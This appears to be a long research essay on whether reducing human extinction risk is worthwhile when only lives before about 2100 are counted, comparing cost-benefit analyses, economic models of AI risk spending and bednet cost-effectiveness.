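| 20 years | 2.0 × 10^11 | 2.0 × 10^11 | 1.6 × 10^11 |
| 75 years | 7.5 × 10^11 | 7.0 × 10^11 | 3.9 × 10^11 |
| 1,000 years | 10^13 | 4.3 × 10^12 | 5.0 × 10^11 |
| A million years | 10^16 | 5.0 × 10^12 | 5.0 × 10^11 |
| A billion years | 10^19 | 5.0 × 10^12 | 5.0 × 10^11 |

With no other risk, extending the horizon from 75 years to a billion multiplies the total by 13 million. If the other risk is 0.2% a year, the longer horizon multiplies the total by only seven, and at 2% a year by less than 1.3. Someone who shares the pessimists' view of the danger and doubts that it will ever pass must therefore discount nearly all of the astronomical figure, but can keep most of the 75-year figure.

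The short count also does without settlements in space, digital minds and any chance of a vast future after survival.

Uncertainty about population also grows quickly after 2100. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (IIASA, 2026) describes projections to 2300 by the demographer Samir KC. In the central scenario, the population falls by 58% between 2100 and 2300, to about 4.2 billion. Across the four scenarios, the population in 2300 ranges from about one billion to more than 15 billion, a 16-fold gap, compared with a 1.6-fold gap in 2100. If the decline in the central scenario is steady, those two centuries add about 1.3 × 10^12 life-years. Extending the horizon from 75 to 275 years would then nearly triple the total.

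Vasco Grilo's objection that preventing extinction may only postpone it is also much weaker over a bounded horizon. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) notes that the effects of projects we can measure accurately, such as those in global health, seem to fade within years or decades, and he expects the same of efforts against extinction. If he is right, and a measure delays an otherwise immediate extinction by only ten years, those years contain 86 billion life-years. Reducing the risk by one basis point is then still worth 8.6 million life-years, about 12% of what it would be worth if humanity survived to 2100. If humanity could instead survive for a billion years, and all of them counted, a ten-year delay would be worth only one hundred-millionth as much as full survival.

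### A danger, and some way to reduce it

None of this shows that anyone can lower the risk by a basis point. If the chance of extinction before 2100 were one in 100,000, eliminating it would lower the risk by only a tenth of a basis point. Ord estimates the risk from all natural dangers combined at one in 10,000 over a century, so eliminating them all would lower the risk by less than a basis point by 2100. The large figures therefore depend on human-made dangers, for which the evidence is much less direct.

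The level of risk matters here, unlike in the Ord-Adamczewski model, where a higher risk shortened the future enough to cancel the benefit of removing more risk. That offset is weaker here because the horizon is already short. Suppose a programme removes 1% of the risk in every year up to 2100. It gains about 56 million life-years if the annual risk is 0.02%, 510 million if it is 0.2%, and 2.2 billion if it is 2%.

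With a constant population, the gain from removing a given share of the risk keeps rising until the risk reaches roughly 2.4% a year, at which point humanity has only a one in six chance of reaching 2100. So on a short horizon, the common-sense view that a greater danger deserves more effort is right over almost the whole plausible range, provided the effort removes the same share of the risk.

Doubts about whether a particular policy works, such as those about cutting nuclear arsenals, don't disappear when the count stops in 2100.

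The calculation also assumes that the years it counts are good. One of Lewis's readers questioned whether the average human life is worth living. Lewis replied that in the latest wave of the World Values Survey, an international poll, Egypt was the only country surveyed where fewer than half of people said they were happy or very happy. The reader thought such answers unreliable, because people may have evolved to overrate their own lives. But most of us would save a drowning child without hesitating over whether the rest of the child's life might not be worth living. The next 75 years will also probably resemble the present far more than the next million years will.

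The reader's other point, about animals, is harder to answer. Tens of billions of farmed animals are alive at any one time, and if their lives are bad and matter a lot, humanity's survival might do more harm than good even before 2100. Lewis mentioned arguments that farming reduces the number of wild animals, whose lives may be worse, but conceded that such estimates could easily change sign. The figures in this section leave animals out, and counting only the next 75 years doesn't resolve the problem for anyone who gives animals great weight.

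### Does the far future change what anyone should do?

The best-known statement of the short-horizon case is Alexander's (2022) blog post *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He complained that effective altruists were introducing people to the danger from AI by asking them to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance that AI able to transform the world would arrive by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2052. If such an AI turned out to be hostile, it might kill the reader and everyone the reader knew. The biosecurity and nuclear projects that longtermists fund are also mostly meant to prevent disasters within 10 to 30 years. Alexander thought the danger was probably concentrated before 2100, which makes that year a natural cut-off, though he didn't propose it as one.

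He also gave the figure of 7,000 lives for a one-in-a-million cut in risk, which counts deaths. The benefit in life-years is smaller than that figure suggests, because the average person who would die has already lived more than two fifths of a normal lifespan.

Others drew the same conclusion. *A case against strong longtermism* attributes to Alexander and the journalist Matthew Yglesias the view that strong longtermism has no real practical applications. *Why say ‘longtermism’ and not just ‘extinction risk’?*, a forum post that uses a hundred-year horizon, mentions an interview in which the economist Tyler Cowen asked William MacAskill whether moral reasoning breaks down for extremely large populations. Its author thinks Cowen would not have had these reservations if MacAskill had defended only reducing extinction risk.

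Alexander did construct a case in which the horizon matters. One option lifts a billion people out of poverty for certain, and the other has a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives when only the next 75 years count, but a longtermist will strongly prefer to prevent the war. Alexander added that he had to invent the guaranteed rescue of a billion people to get this result, and that such choices almost never arise.

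Lundgren and Kudlek (2024), in *What we owe (to) the present*, use a similar observation to object to strong longtermism. They question whether the far future can be a "difference-maker" in moral decisions. They also argue that strong longtermism, taken seriously, would permit or even require people to harm those living now and in the near future.

These criticisms are in tension, because if the far future never changed a decision, strong longtermism could hardly recommend harming anyone for its sake. But a longtermist who answers the second criticism by saying that the two views agree in practice strengthens the first. The better answer is that people can agree on which projects are good and disagree on how much to give up for them. If cutting extinction risk by one basis point is worth a million lives on one count and a trillion on the other, the two counts could justify very different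 sacrifices.

MacAskill replied to Alexander that the danger would justify far more effort "even if everyone only cared about the next 20 years". On the UN's projections, those 20 years contain about 1.8 × 10^11 life-years, a quarter of the 75-year total. But he thought the agreement between the two views was fragile. If AI progress slowed and the near-term risk turned out to be low, people who had joined the effort for their own safety would have no reason to stay. They might also decide that a well-behaved AI could help people now alive so much that getting it sooner was worth the risk.

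Bostrom has since made an argument of this kind. He deliberately considers only the interests of existing people, who have 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligent AI would either kill everyone immediately or cure ageing and raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that it kills everyone, building it increases people's expected lifespan whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

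which is true for any risk below about 97%. This compares building the AI at once with never building it. When Bostrom allows time for safety research, the best choice is often to wait, though usually for less than ten years.

Most of those 1,400 years lie beyond 2100, so the acceptable risk is lower with a 75-year horizon. If nobody who survived the AI's arrival died before the horizon, existing people would gain at most 35 years each, and the acceptable risk would fall to about 47%. If we also count the people who would be born in that time, whose births a catastrophe would prevent, it falls to about 28%. That is still an extraordinary gamble, and if we count the far future, it would mean losing 2.8 × 10^15 expected lives even on Bostrom's cautious estimate of the number of future lives. The length of the horizon may make little difference to whether an asteroid survey is worthwhile, but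 it matters a great deal for a technology that could either kill the people alive today or greatly prolong their lives.

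## Does ordinary cost-benefit analysis support large spending?

The 733 billion life-years at stake before 2101 make even a small cut in extinction risk seem valuable, but a government with a limited budget could also spend the money on safer roads or cleaner air. Cost-benefit analysis, the usual way to compare such projects, expresses every benefit and cost in money. A policy passes if its total benefits exceed its total costs. For policies that save lives, this requires putting a monetary value on a lower risk of death.

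### The value of a statistical life

*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains the value of a statistical life with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 on average to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

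Economists estimate this value by asking people directly or by watching what they do, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. If officials expect a new road barrier to prevent ten deaths, they count a benefit of $142 million. They also discount benefits that arrive later. In 2023 the White House budget office lowered the standard discount rates from 3% and 7% a year to 2%. The office restored the older guidance in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

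The method is less secure in American government than it was. Bloomberg Law reported that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths prevented by its rules on fine particles and ozone, because it considered its past estimates too uncertain.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley apply cost-benefit analysis to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. Their figures therefore cover both extinction and disasters that humanity would survive.

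Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 17%. If the risk is constant over the century, that is 1.85% per decade. A disaster that killed five billion people would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years. Shulman and Thornley estimate that this is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

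They then list things the US government could do. It could guard against pandemics by developing better protective equipment and prototype vaccines, making laboratories safer, and building a "Nucleic Acid Observatory" to search waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. It could make nuclear war less likely by taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. It could also pay for research on AI safety and governance. The items they price come to $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion.

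Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 of 330 million people in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, this is worth $1.27 trillion. They also suppose that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which is still 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if the analysis counts only them.

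These assumptions are meant to be cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With the Transportation Department's main 2021 figure of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The 17% risk doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation of the benefit. It only makes the assumed cut more believable, since nobody can remove more risk than there is. The choice of discount rate changes the result by less than half, and the choice between the two values of life by about two thirds. The assumed cut matters most, because Shulman and Thornley's own two figures for it differ by a factor of five and the truth could easily lie outside them. Here is the ratio of benefits to costs for several cuts:

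| Cut in the risk of a global catastrophe over ten years | $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $11.8 million per life, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 8.1 | 20 |
| 0.1 points | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.05 points | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 points | 0.16 | 0.4 |

The package costs more than it returns on either set of assumptions if the cautious estimate of the cut in risk is ten times too large. If the favourable estimate is ten times too large, the package still returns twice its cost at the higher value of life. It breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points in the first column and 0.025 in the second.

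The budget also casts doubt on the favourable figure. About $300 billion of the $320 billion is for biosecurity, with roughly $10 billion each for nuclear weapons and AI. But Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics is only 0.3 points per decade. Even if the biosecurity measures eliminated that risk, the remaining 0.2 points of the reduction would have to come from the $20 billion spent on nuclear weapons and AI. Shulman and Thornley can answer that Ord's 3% leaves out pandemics that kill five billion people without ending civilisation, so the true risk from pandemics is higher.

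They make a better argument for the biosecurity measures in a footnote, and the case for the package is stronger when those measures are assessed separately from the rest. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, lowering the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. The measures cost about $30 billion a year, so they pay for themselves if they prevent nearly one such pandemic in five, even if they do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. To be justified, the other $20 billion then needs to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by only 0.003 percentage points, or one chance in 32,000, even on the cautious assumptions.

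### Why not base policy on the far future?

Shulman and Thornley recommend this method to longtermists as well. They object that the best-known longtermist argument would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today for a slightly better chance of survival. A government that accepted it could pay researchers large salaries to stay out of risky fields, and build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. To afford this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would not keep it in office.

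Cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety. Shulman and Thornley also claim that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy, since the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and further measures reduce the risk by less. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research halves the first probability and the Nucleic Acid Observatory halves the second. Either measure alone reduces the total risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, adding the other reduces it by only a quarter of a point.

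"Almost as much" is true of the probabilities in the example, but the difference still matters enormously to someone who accepts the astronomical value thesis. On Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10^16 future lives, a quarter of a percentage point is worth 25 trillion lives.

Ordinary analysis would neglect a refuge where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild, because it would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley propose counting citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what they would give to uphold their moral commitments. This has precedents. When the US Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-run survival, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

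Longtermists could try to raise that figure by persuasion. In one survey, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when researchers told them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But people can give these answers without paying anything, and EPA's Science Advisory Board found the evidence too thin to adjust the value of lower risks for altruism, so the $5 is only an illustration.

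Toby Ord rejected the overshoot argument in a public exchange with the authors. He said that many moral views treat extinction as especially bad, including the view that each generation belongs to a partnership stretching back 10,000 generations and must not break it. He saw no reason why all these views should demand extreme sacrifices. Even someone who thinks people matter equally whenever they live can accept limits on what a government may force on its citizens, just as someone who thinks people matter equally wherever they live can. Longtermists may also be unsure about ethics, and they can take account of what is politically feasible.

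Ord added that his own proposals were modest. The world spends less than 0.001% of its income on reducing existential risk. He had suggested raising this at least a hundredfold, with 1% as a possible long-term goal. He thought this was similar to Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion, which is about 2% of a year's American GDP.

The authors replied that they were objecting only to the argument from the enormous number of future lives. They agreed that other longtermist arguments don't justify excessive spending, but said a government can't use those arguments to determine how much risk a measure must remove per billion dollars to deserve funding. They also pointed out that their $400 billion covers ten years, so the annual cost is a tenth of what Ord's comparison suggests.

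Ord is right that longtermism doesn't have to be tyrannical. But the limits he describes come from other parts of ethics and politics, and unlike cost-benefit analysis, they don't provide a rule for how much to spend. The sums that cost-benefit analysis justifies may not always be modest, though.

### Two economic models with much larger sums

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones concludes that spending far more than $400 billion would be justified. He starts with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a disease that killed around 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita.

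In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for a number of years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. If x is spending on safety, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ the share of it that money can remove, and α the effectiveness of the money. The person should keep spending until the last dollar's worth of consumption is worth exactly as much as the extra chance of staying alive. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, it arrives after ten years, and half of it is removable. Spending a whole year's GDP would lower it from 1% to 0.75%. Future generations count for nothing.

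In the model, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different inputs, including risks anywhere from zero to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs, but it was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

The baseline answer is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. GDP per head is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. This lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model compares the value of a person's remaining life with one year of reduced consumption, even though consumption is reduced for ten. If we count all ten years, the best amount to spend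 in the baseline case is zero. With the other inputs unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at a risk of 5% the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is also too high.

This doesn't refute Shulman and Thornley, because Jones is much more pessimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. On his baseline assumptions, $400 billion would lower it by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of their cautious figure. In slides from August 2025, Jones makes the smaller claim that spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. That is true if spending reduces the risk as much as Shulman and Thornley think, or if the risk is several times his baseline.

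Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first ask how much risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. They imagine a benevolent planner who can allow AI to take over the economy. If its goals match those of humanity, consumption grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If they don't, everyone dies at once. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner should accept the gamble only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage has 0.0028%, but their table and their discussion both give the higher figure.)

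That threshold depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner represent this with a parameter, θ. The 0.28% figure assumes θ = 1.5, which they consider realistic. For θ = 1, the planner would accept a risk of 45%, and for θ = 2, only about 0.001%. When θ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, and people who are already close to it gain little from getting richer.

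How close people are to the highest possible well-being also depends on how far their consumption exceeds the level at which life is worth nothing. The published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. For θ = 1.5, this puts them at 99.5% of the highest possible well-being, so growth can hardly help them. If they consumed only 100 times that level, the same formula would allow a risk of about 6%. The model also leaves out medical progress. In earlier work that Jones summarises in his slides, even quite cautious people would accept a risk of about 25% if AI halved their death rate from other causes.

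Growiec and Prettner also ask how much the planner would pay to remove the danger. With θ = 1, which they chose to keep the answer low, the planner would give up as much as 87.5% of consumption every year for ever to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds if consumption grows by 30% a year, because people would be back at today's standard of living in about seven years. The figure is the value of complete safety, and it doesn't show that anyone can buy complete safety or that the first billion dollars would reduce the risk at all.

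Jones leaves future generations out of his main results. Growiec and Prettner's planner counts them but discounts their welfare, by 3% a year in the cases above. In both models, the optimal sacrifice can still be larger than most longtermists ask for. If the danger is great enough, an analysis can justify a larger sacrifice than voters now accept, even when it gives the far future little or no weight.

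### Do small risks scale up to everyone's death?

One objection is that what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, such as by buying a smoke alarm, doesn't show how much they would pay to prevent human extinction. According to the EPA's guide, the agency's rules typically lower a person's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and its valuations apply to changes of roughly that size.

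But reducing the risk of an enormous catastrophe can mean only a small change in risk for each person. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious case, the spending lowers each American's risk of dying by about 1 in 18,000 a year, well within the EPA's range. It costs each of 330 million Americans about $120 a year. At $7 million per life, the lower risk is worth about $385 a year to each of them before discounting, which makes the spending comparable to an ordinary safety purchase.

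The objection is much stronger against large changes in risk. At $10 million per life, removing a 10% risk of death would be worth $1 million per person, or nearly twelve years of GDP per head, which most people could never pay. Simple multiplication overstates what people would pay because each further sacrifice hurts more than the last. Jones's model allows for this, so doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises his recommended spending by less than half.

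Another difficulty is that extinction would kill everyone together. A parent who takes a dangerous job can expect the children to survive, but in an extinction they would die too. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary argument that creatures should fear a shared risk more than an equal risk that strikes individuals separately, because survivors can make up for scattered deaths by having children. If people do feel this way, a value of life estimated from wages for dangerous jobs is too low for extinction.

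### Guesses about the risk and about the cure

Estimates of the risk differ widely. Growiec and Prettner report that, as of March 2026, the average forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, was a 5% chance that humanity will be extinct or nearly extinct by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. The forecast may be too low, because forecasters who predict survival lose nothing if they are wrong.

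Individual estimates of the risk from AI range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). Yoshua Bengio puts it at about 20% and Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%, although they and LeCun shared computer science's highest prize for the same line of research. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10–25%. A group of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave 0.38%, though that was in a 2022 tournament. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

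These numbers are not strictly comparable. Growiec and Prettner took most of the individuals' estimates from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. Some people on that list include permanent loss of human control in their estimates, which might kill nobody. Still, the highest estimate is almost 10,000 times the lowest, and differences in definition don't explain a gap that large.

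The disagreement matters less for a small budget than for a large one. Take the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI. With their cautious value of life and discount rate, it passes the test if it lowers the risk of extinction in the next decade by about 0.00085 points, or one chance in 117,000. If each estimate refers to extinction by 2100 and the danger is spread evenly over the decades, the money has to remove the following share of the decade's risk:

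| Source of the estimate | Risk from AI by 2100 | Risk in one decade | Share that $10 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 50% | 8.8% | 0.01% |
| Metaculus | 3% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.05% | 1.7% |
| LeCun | 0.01% | 0.0013% | 64% |

Someone who accepts the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk can support this spending if it removes about a sixtieth of that risk, while someone who agrees with LeCun would have to believe that the spending removes most of the risk. The superforecasters' estimate is far too low to justify spending on the scale of Jones's 8% of GDP a year.

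How much of the risk money can remove is harder to estimate than the risk itself. To defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim precise but isn't evidence for it. They admit that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do. We also have to subtract any catastrophes a measure causes from those it prevents. If $10 billion of AI research prevented extinction in one world in 50,000 but caused it in one in 80,000, it would fail the test.

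The EPA found its air pollution estimates too uncertain to use, even though researchers can compare death rates in clean and dirty air. No such comparison is possible for extinction, so by that standard analysts would never count any benefit from preventing it. But for a well-chosen safety measure, a benefit of zero is less likely to be right than most of the guesses it would replace.

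## On a short horizon, does it beat other ways of saving lives?

A safety measure can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best way to save lives, because the same money might save more lives if spent on bednets. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to Jones, while bednets save a child for roughly $5,000. Lowering the risk of extinction by one basis point saves 33,000 Americans in expectation, so the US government could justify paying $330 billion, even counting only American lives. A donor who could buy bednets instead should pay only about a hundredth as much.

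### The break-even price

Suppose $5,000 spent on bednets saves a young child who then lives another 60 years, so that each life-year costs about $83. If extinction could come at any time up to 2100, lowering its probability by one basis point saves about 38 million life-years, as many as saving 630,000 children. Doing the same with bednets would cost

630,000 × $5,000 ≈ $3.15 billion.

This is the break-even price. A measure that removes a basis point for less than this saves more life-years per dollar than bednets do. The price depends on who counts and on when the extinction would come:

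| Who counts | Extinction would come at once | Equally likely at any time to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who lives before 2101 | $6.1 billion | $3.15 billion |
| Only people alive today | $2.8 billion | $1.0 billion |

Other dangers lower the break-even price, but this is partly offset because they would also kill some of the children whom the nets save. If those dangers amount to 2% a year, removing a basis point of risk saves only 15 million life-years, but a rescued child can also expect only about 35 more years instead of 60. The break-even price is then about $2.1 billion.

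Other writers have reached similar figures. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would save lives more cheaply than the best global health charities if it cost less than $234 billion. That is $2.34 billion per basis point, which is consistent with saving 780,000 lives at $3,000 each. Alexander's figure of $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction in risk comes to $3 billion per basis point.

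Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package doesn't meet this standard. It costs $40 billion per basis point of risk removed if it removes ten, their cautious assumption, and $8 billion if it removes fifty, their favourable one. Both figures exceed even the $6.1 billion in the table, although the package passes a cost-benefit test either way. This gives a donor choosing between the package and bednets a reason to reject it, but not a government that would otherwise spend the money on roads. Lewis similarly concluded in 2018 that, at roughly $10,000 per life-year, reducing existential risk was a good buy for someone who counts only existing people, but unlikely to be the best one.

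### What does a basis point cost?

Eli Lifland compared existential risk work with other ways of saving lives, counting only people alive today. Lifland estimated the cost per life saved at $4,500 for bednets, $375 for AI safety, $1,000 for biosecurity and $1,250 for preventing nuclear war. Rethink Priorities cites Lifland's range for existential risk work as $125 to $1,250. Taken literally, these figures mean that existential risk work saves between 4 and 36 times as many lives per dollar as bednets. Lifland nevertheless called the options roughly equal, because the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

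The details justify that caution. The AI figure starts from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. Lifland had to guess that the spending would last 30 years and that the 1% meant a hundredth of the existing risk, which Ord puts at 10%. For biosecurity, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme would cost about $104,000 per life saved if the risk is 3%, which is Ord's estimate. Lifland reduced this to $1,000, partly because the original estimate was meant to be conservative and partly because the programme would also prevent smaller pandemics.

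The range of $125 to $1,250 has an even weaker basis. It comes from a proposal to fund projects that remove a basis point of risk for between $100 million and $1 billion. A reader pointed out that this is the price funders should be willing to pay, which doesn't show that any project reduces risk by that much for the money. The researcher behind the proposal replied that many of the numbers came from an afternoon's thought, and later said there were more reasons to raise them than to lower them.

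Other estimates are much higher. They describe different kinds of work, and some include catastrophes that leave survivors, but converting them all to the cost of a basis point shows how far apart they are:

| Estimate | Kind of work | Cost of a basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | AI safety | $0.3 billion |
| Lifland | Biosecurity | $0.8 billion |
| Todd, as Tarsney reports it | Existential risk in general | $1 billion |
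| Greaves and MacAskill | AI safety | $10 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley | Biosecurity, nuclear weapons and AI | $8 billion to $40 billion |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, with Ord's 3% risk | Health systems | $83 billion |

Only the first three estimates are below $3.15 billion per basis point, the price at which reducing extinction risk is as cost-effective as bednets. But the higher estimates are deliberately cautious. If the risk from AI is 5% instead of Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1%, and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of that risk, a basis point costs $0.2 billion and AI safety is about 16 times as cost-effective as bednets.

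*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* discusses getting better evidence by measuring intermediate results such as research papers, policy work and mentoring. These measurements may help a donor choose between two research groups, but to compare either group with bednets, the donor still needs an estimate of how much a paper reduces risk.

Lifland also found it suspicious that the same projects would be best whether future people count equally or not at all. Existential risk work was first recommended for its effect on the far future, so it would be a coincidence if it were also the cheapest way to save people alive today.

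### The first billion and the next

Funders usually pay for the best opportunities first, so each further dollar tends to achieve less. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours guessed that the first $1 billion spent on reducing existential risk was very cost-effective, but that returns would be 10 to 100 times lower once the tens or hundreds of billions he expected to follow had been spent. He thought $10 billion might remove one percentage point of risk, and that removing the next might take over $100 billion.

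A common assumption is that each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk. The price of the next basis point is then proportional to the total already spent. Suppose the total so far is $3 billion and the next basis point costs $0.3 billion, about a tenth of the break-even price. Once the total reaches $31.5 billion, the price is $3.15 billion and the next dollar does no more good than a dollar spent on bednets. But the additional $28.5 billion removes about 23.5 basis points at an average price of $1.2 billion, so the programme as a whole is a much better use of money than bednets.

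A government planning the whole programme should consider the average cost of reducing risk by a basis point, but for a donor who contributes at the end, the cost of the next basis point is what matters. This is why Todd thought someone who gives no weight to future generations could reasonably prefer bednets, even if the early spending on existential risk had been an excellent investment.

The early returns may not have been so high. Lifland doubted that AI safety had any easy problems to solve first, because researchers didn't yet agree on how to approach the subject. Returns could even rise for a while as a new field grows large enough for people to build on one another's work.

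### Projects that might do nothing, or harm

In a 2023 study for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy tested the short-horizon case on twelve imaginary projects costing $100 million each. She counted people over the next 120 to 180 years, long enough to cover the lives of our grandchildren and perhaps our great-great-grandchildren. A project had to reduce risk by about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion to do ten times as much good as bednets. It would therefore match bednets at about 0.15 basis points per $1 billion, or $6.7 billion per basis point. This is twice the price derived above, partly because her window is about twice as long.

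Duffy's two most conservative projects did 0.7 and 2.5 times as much good as bednets, and the next three did about 5 to 10 times as much. But two projects with the same expected value can carry very different risks. One of her projects has an 81% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe and a 9% chance of raising it. Another has an 11% chance of lowering it and a 9% chance of raising it, but removes ten times as much risk if it succeeds. Here is roughly how each compares with bednets, in years of healthy life per $1,000, adjusted for several attitudes to risk:

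| Attitude to risk | Bednets | Reliable project | Unreliable project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 19 | 844 | 806 |
| Averse to achieving nothing or causing harm | 16 | 100 | −500 |
| Strongly averse to raising the probability of catastrophe | 16 | 630 | −400 |
| Averse to the worst outcomes for the world | 20 | 130 | 130 |

The second row uses one of Duffy's two models of that attitude. Under the other model, even the reliable project scores about −16. So a donor who dislikes causing harm may prefer bednets, even though both projects have more than 40 times the expected value of bednets. If Greaves and MacAskill are right that altruists should care about the state of the world and not about their own contribution to it, the last row is the relevant one, and both projects still do about six times as much good as bednets.

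Duffy's model is generous to existential risk work in assuming that every project does more good than harm in expectation and that the next dollar achieves as much as the first. Bednets also aren't the strongest competitor. Campaigns against battery cages score 1,132 using Rethink Priorities' own estimates of how much chickens can suffer, more than any of the projects Duffy considers plausible, though they score only 73 using much lower estimates.

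### Where to stop the count

A cross-cause model that Rethink Priorities released in the same year stops after 1,000 years by default. It draws 150,000 random combinations of assumptions and outcomes and averages the results. A project with a one in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction will succeed in only one or two of these draws on average. When the model includes a long future, a single success may save enough people to fill a galaxy, and a single failure may prevent as many from existing. The average therefore swung between positive and negative from one run to the next, and the developers found that it settled only after billions of draws.

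Stopping at 1,000 years limits how much one draw can contribute. One user objected that this cutoff was far too short for a longtermist and several times too long for the short-horizon case. Another thought the default settings undervalued work on the far future by a factor of more than 10^20. The developers agreed that the cutoff was a compromise.

Rethink Priorities (2026) now uses a later model to distribute money through its Cross-Cause Fund, which launched in May. The fund pools donations and divides them among eight other funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that it distributed more than $700,000 in its first round.

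The Cross-Cause Fund doesn't adopt a single horizon. At its launch it used 14 worldviews, each a set of moral and empirical assumptions with its own credence. A worldview gives effects in each of six periods a weight between 0 and 1, from the first five years to everything after 500 years. If wₖ is the weight for period k and Iₖ is the effect in that period, a fund's score is

w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + w₆I₆,

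with adjustments for risk and for the kind of benefit. Five of the worldviews, with 30% of the credence between them, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away, according to Rethink Priorities.

The choice between zero and a small weight matters more than the choice between a small weight and a large one. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives, removing a basis point of extinction risk saves about 10^12 life-years. Even with a weight of 1%, that counts as 10^10 life-years, more than 250 times the 38 million saved before 2101. The fund keeps this one number from determining the whole allocation by giving each worldview some influence over how the money is divided.

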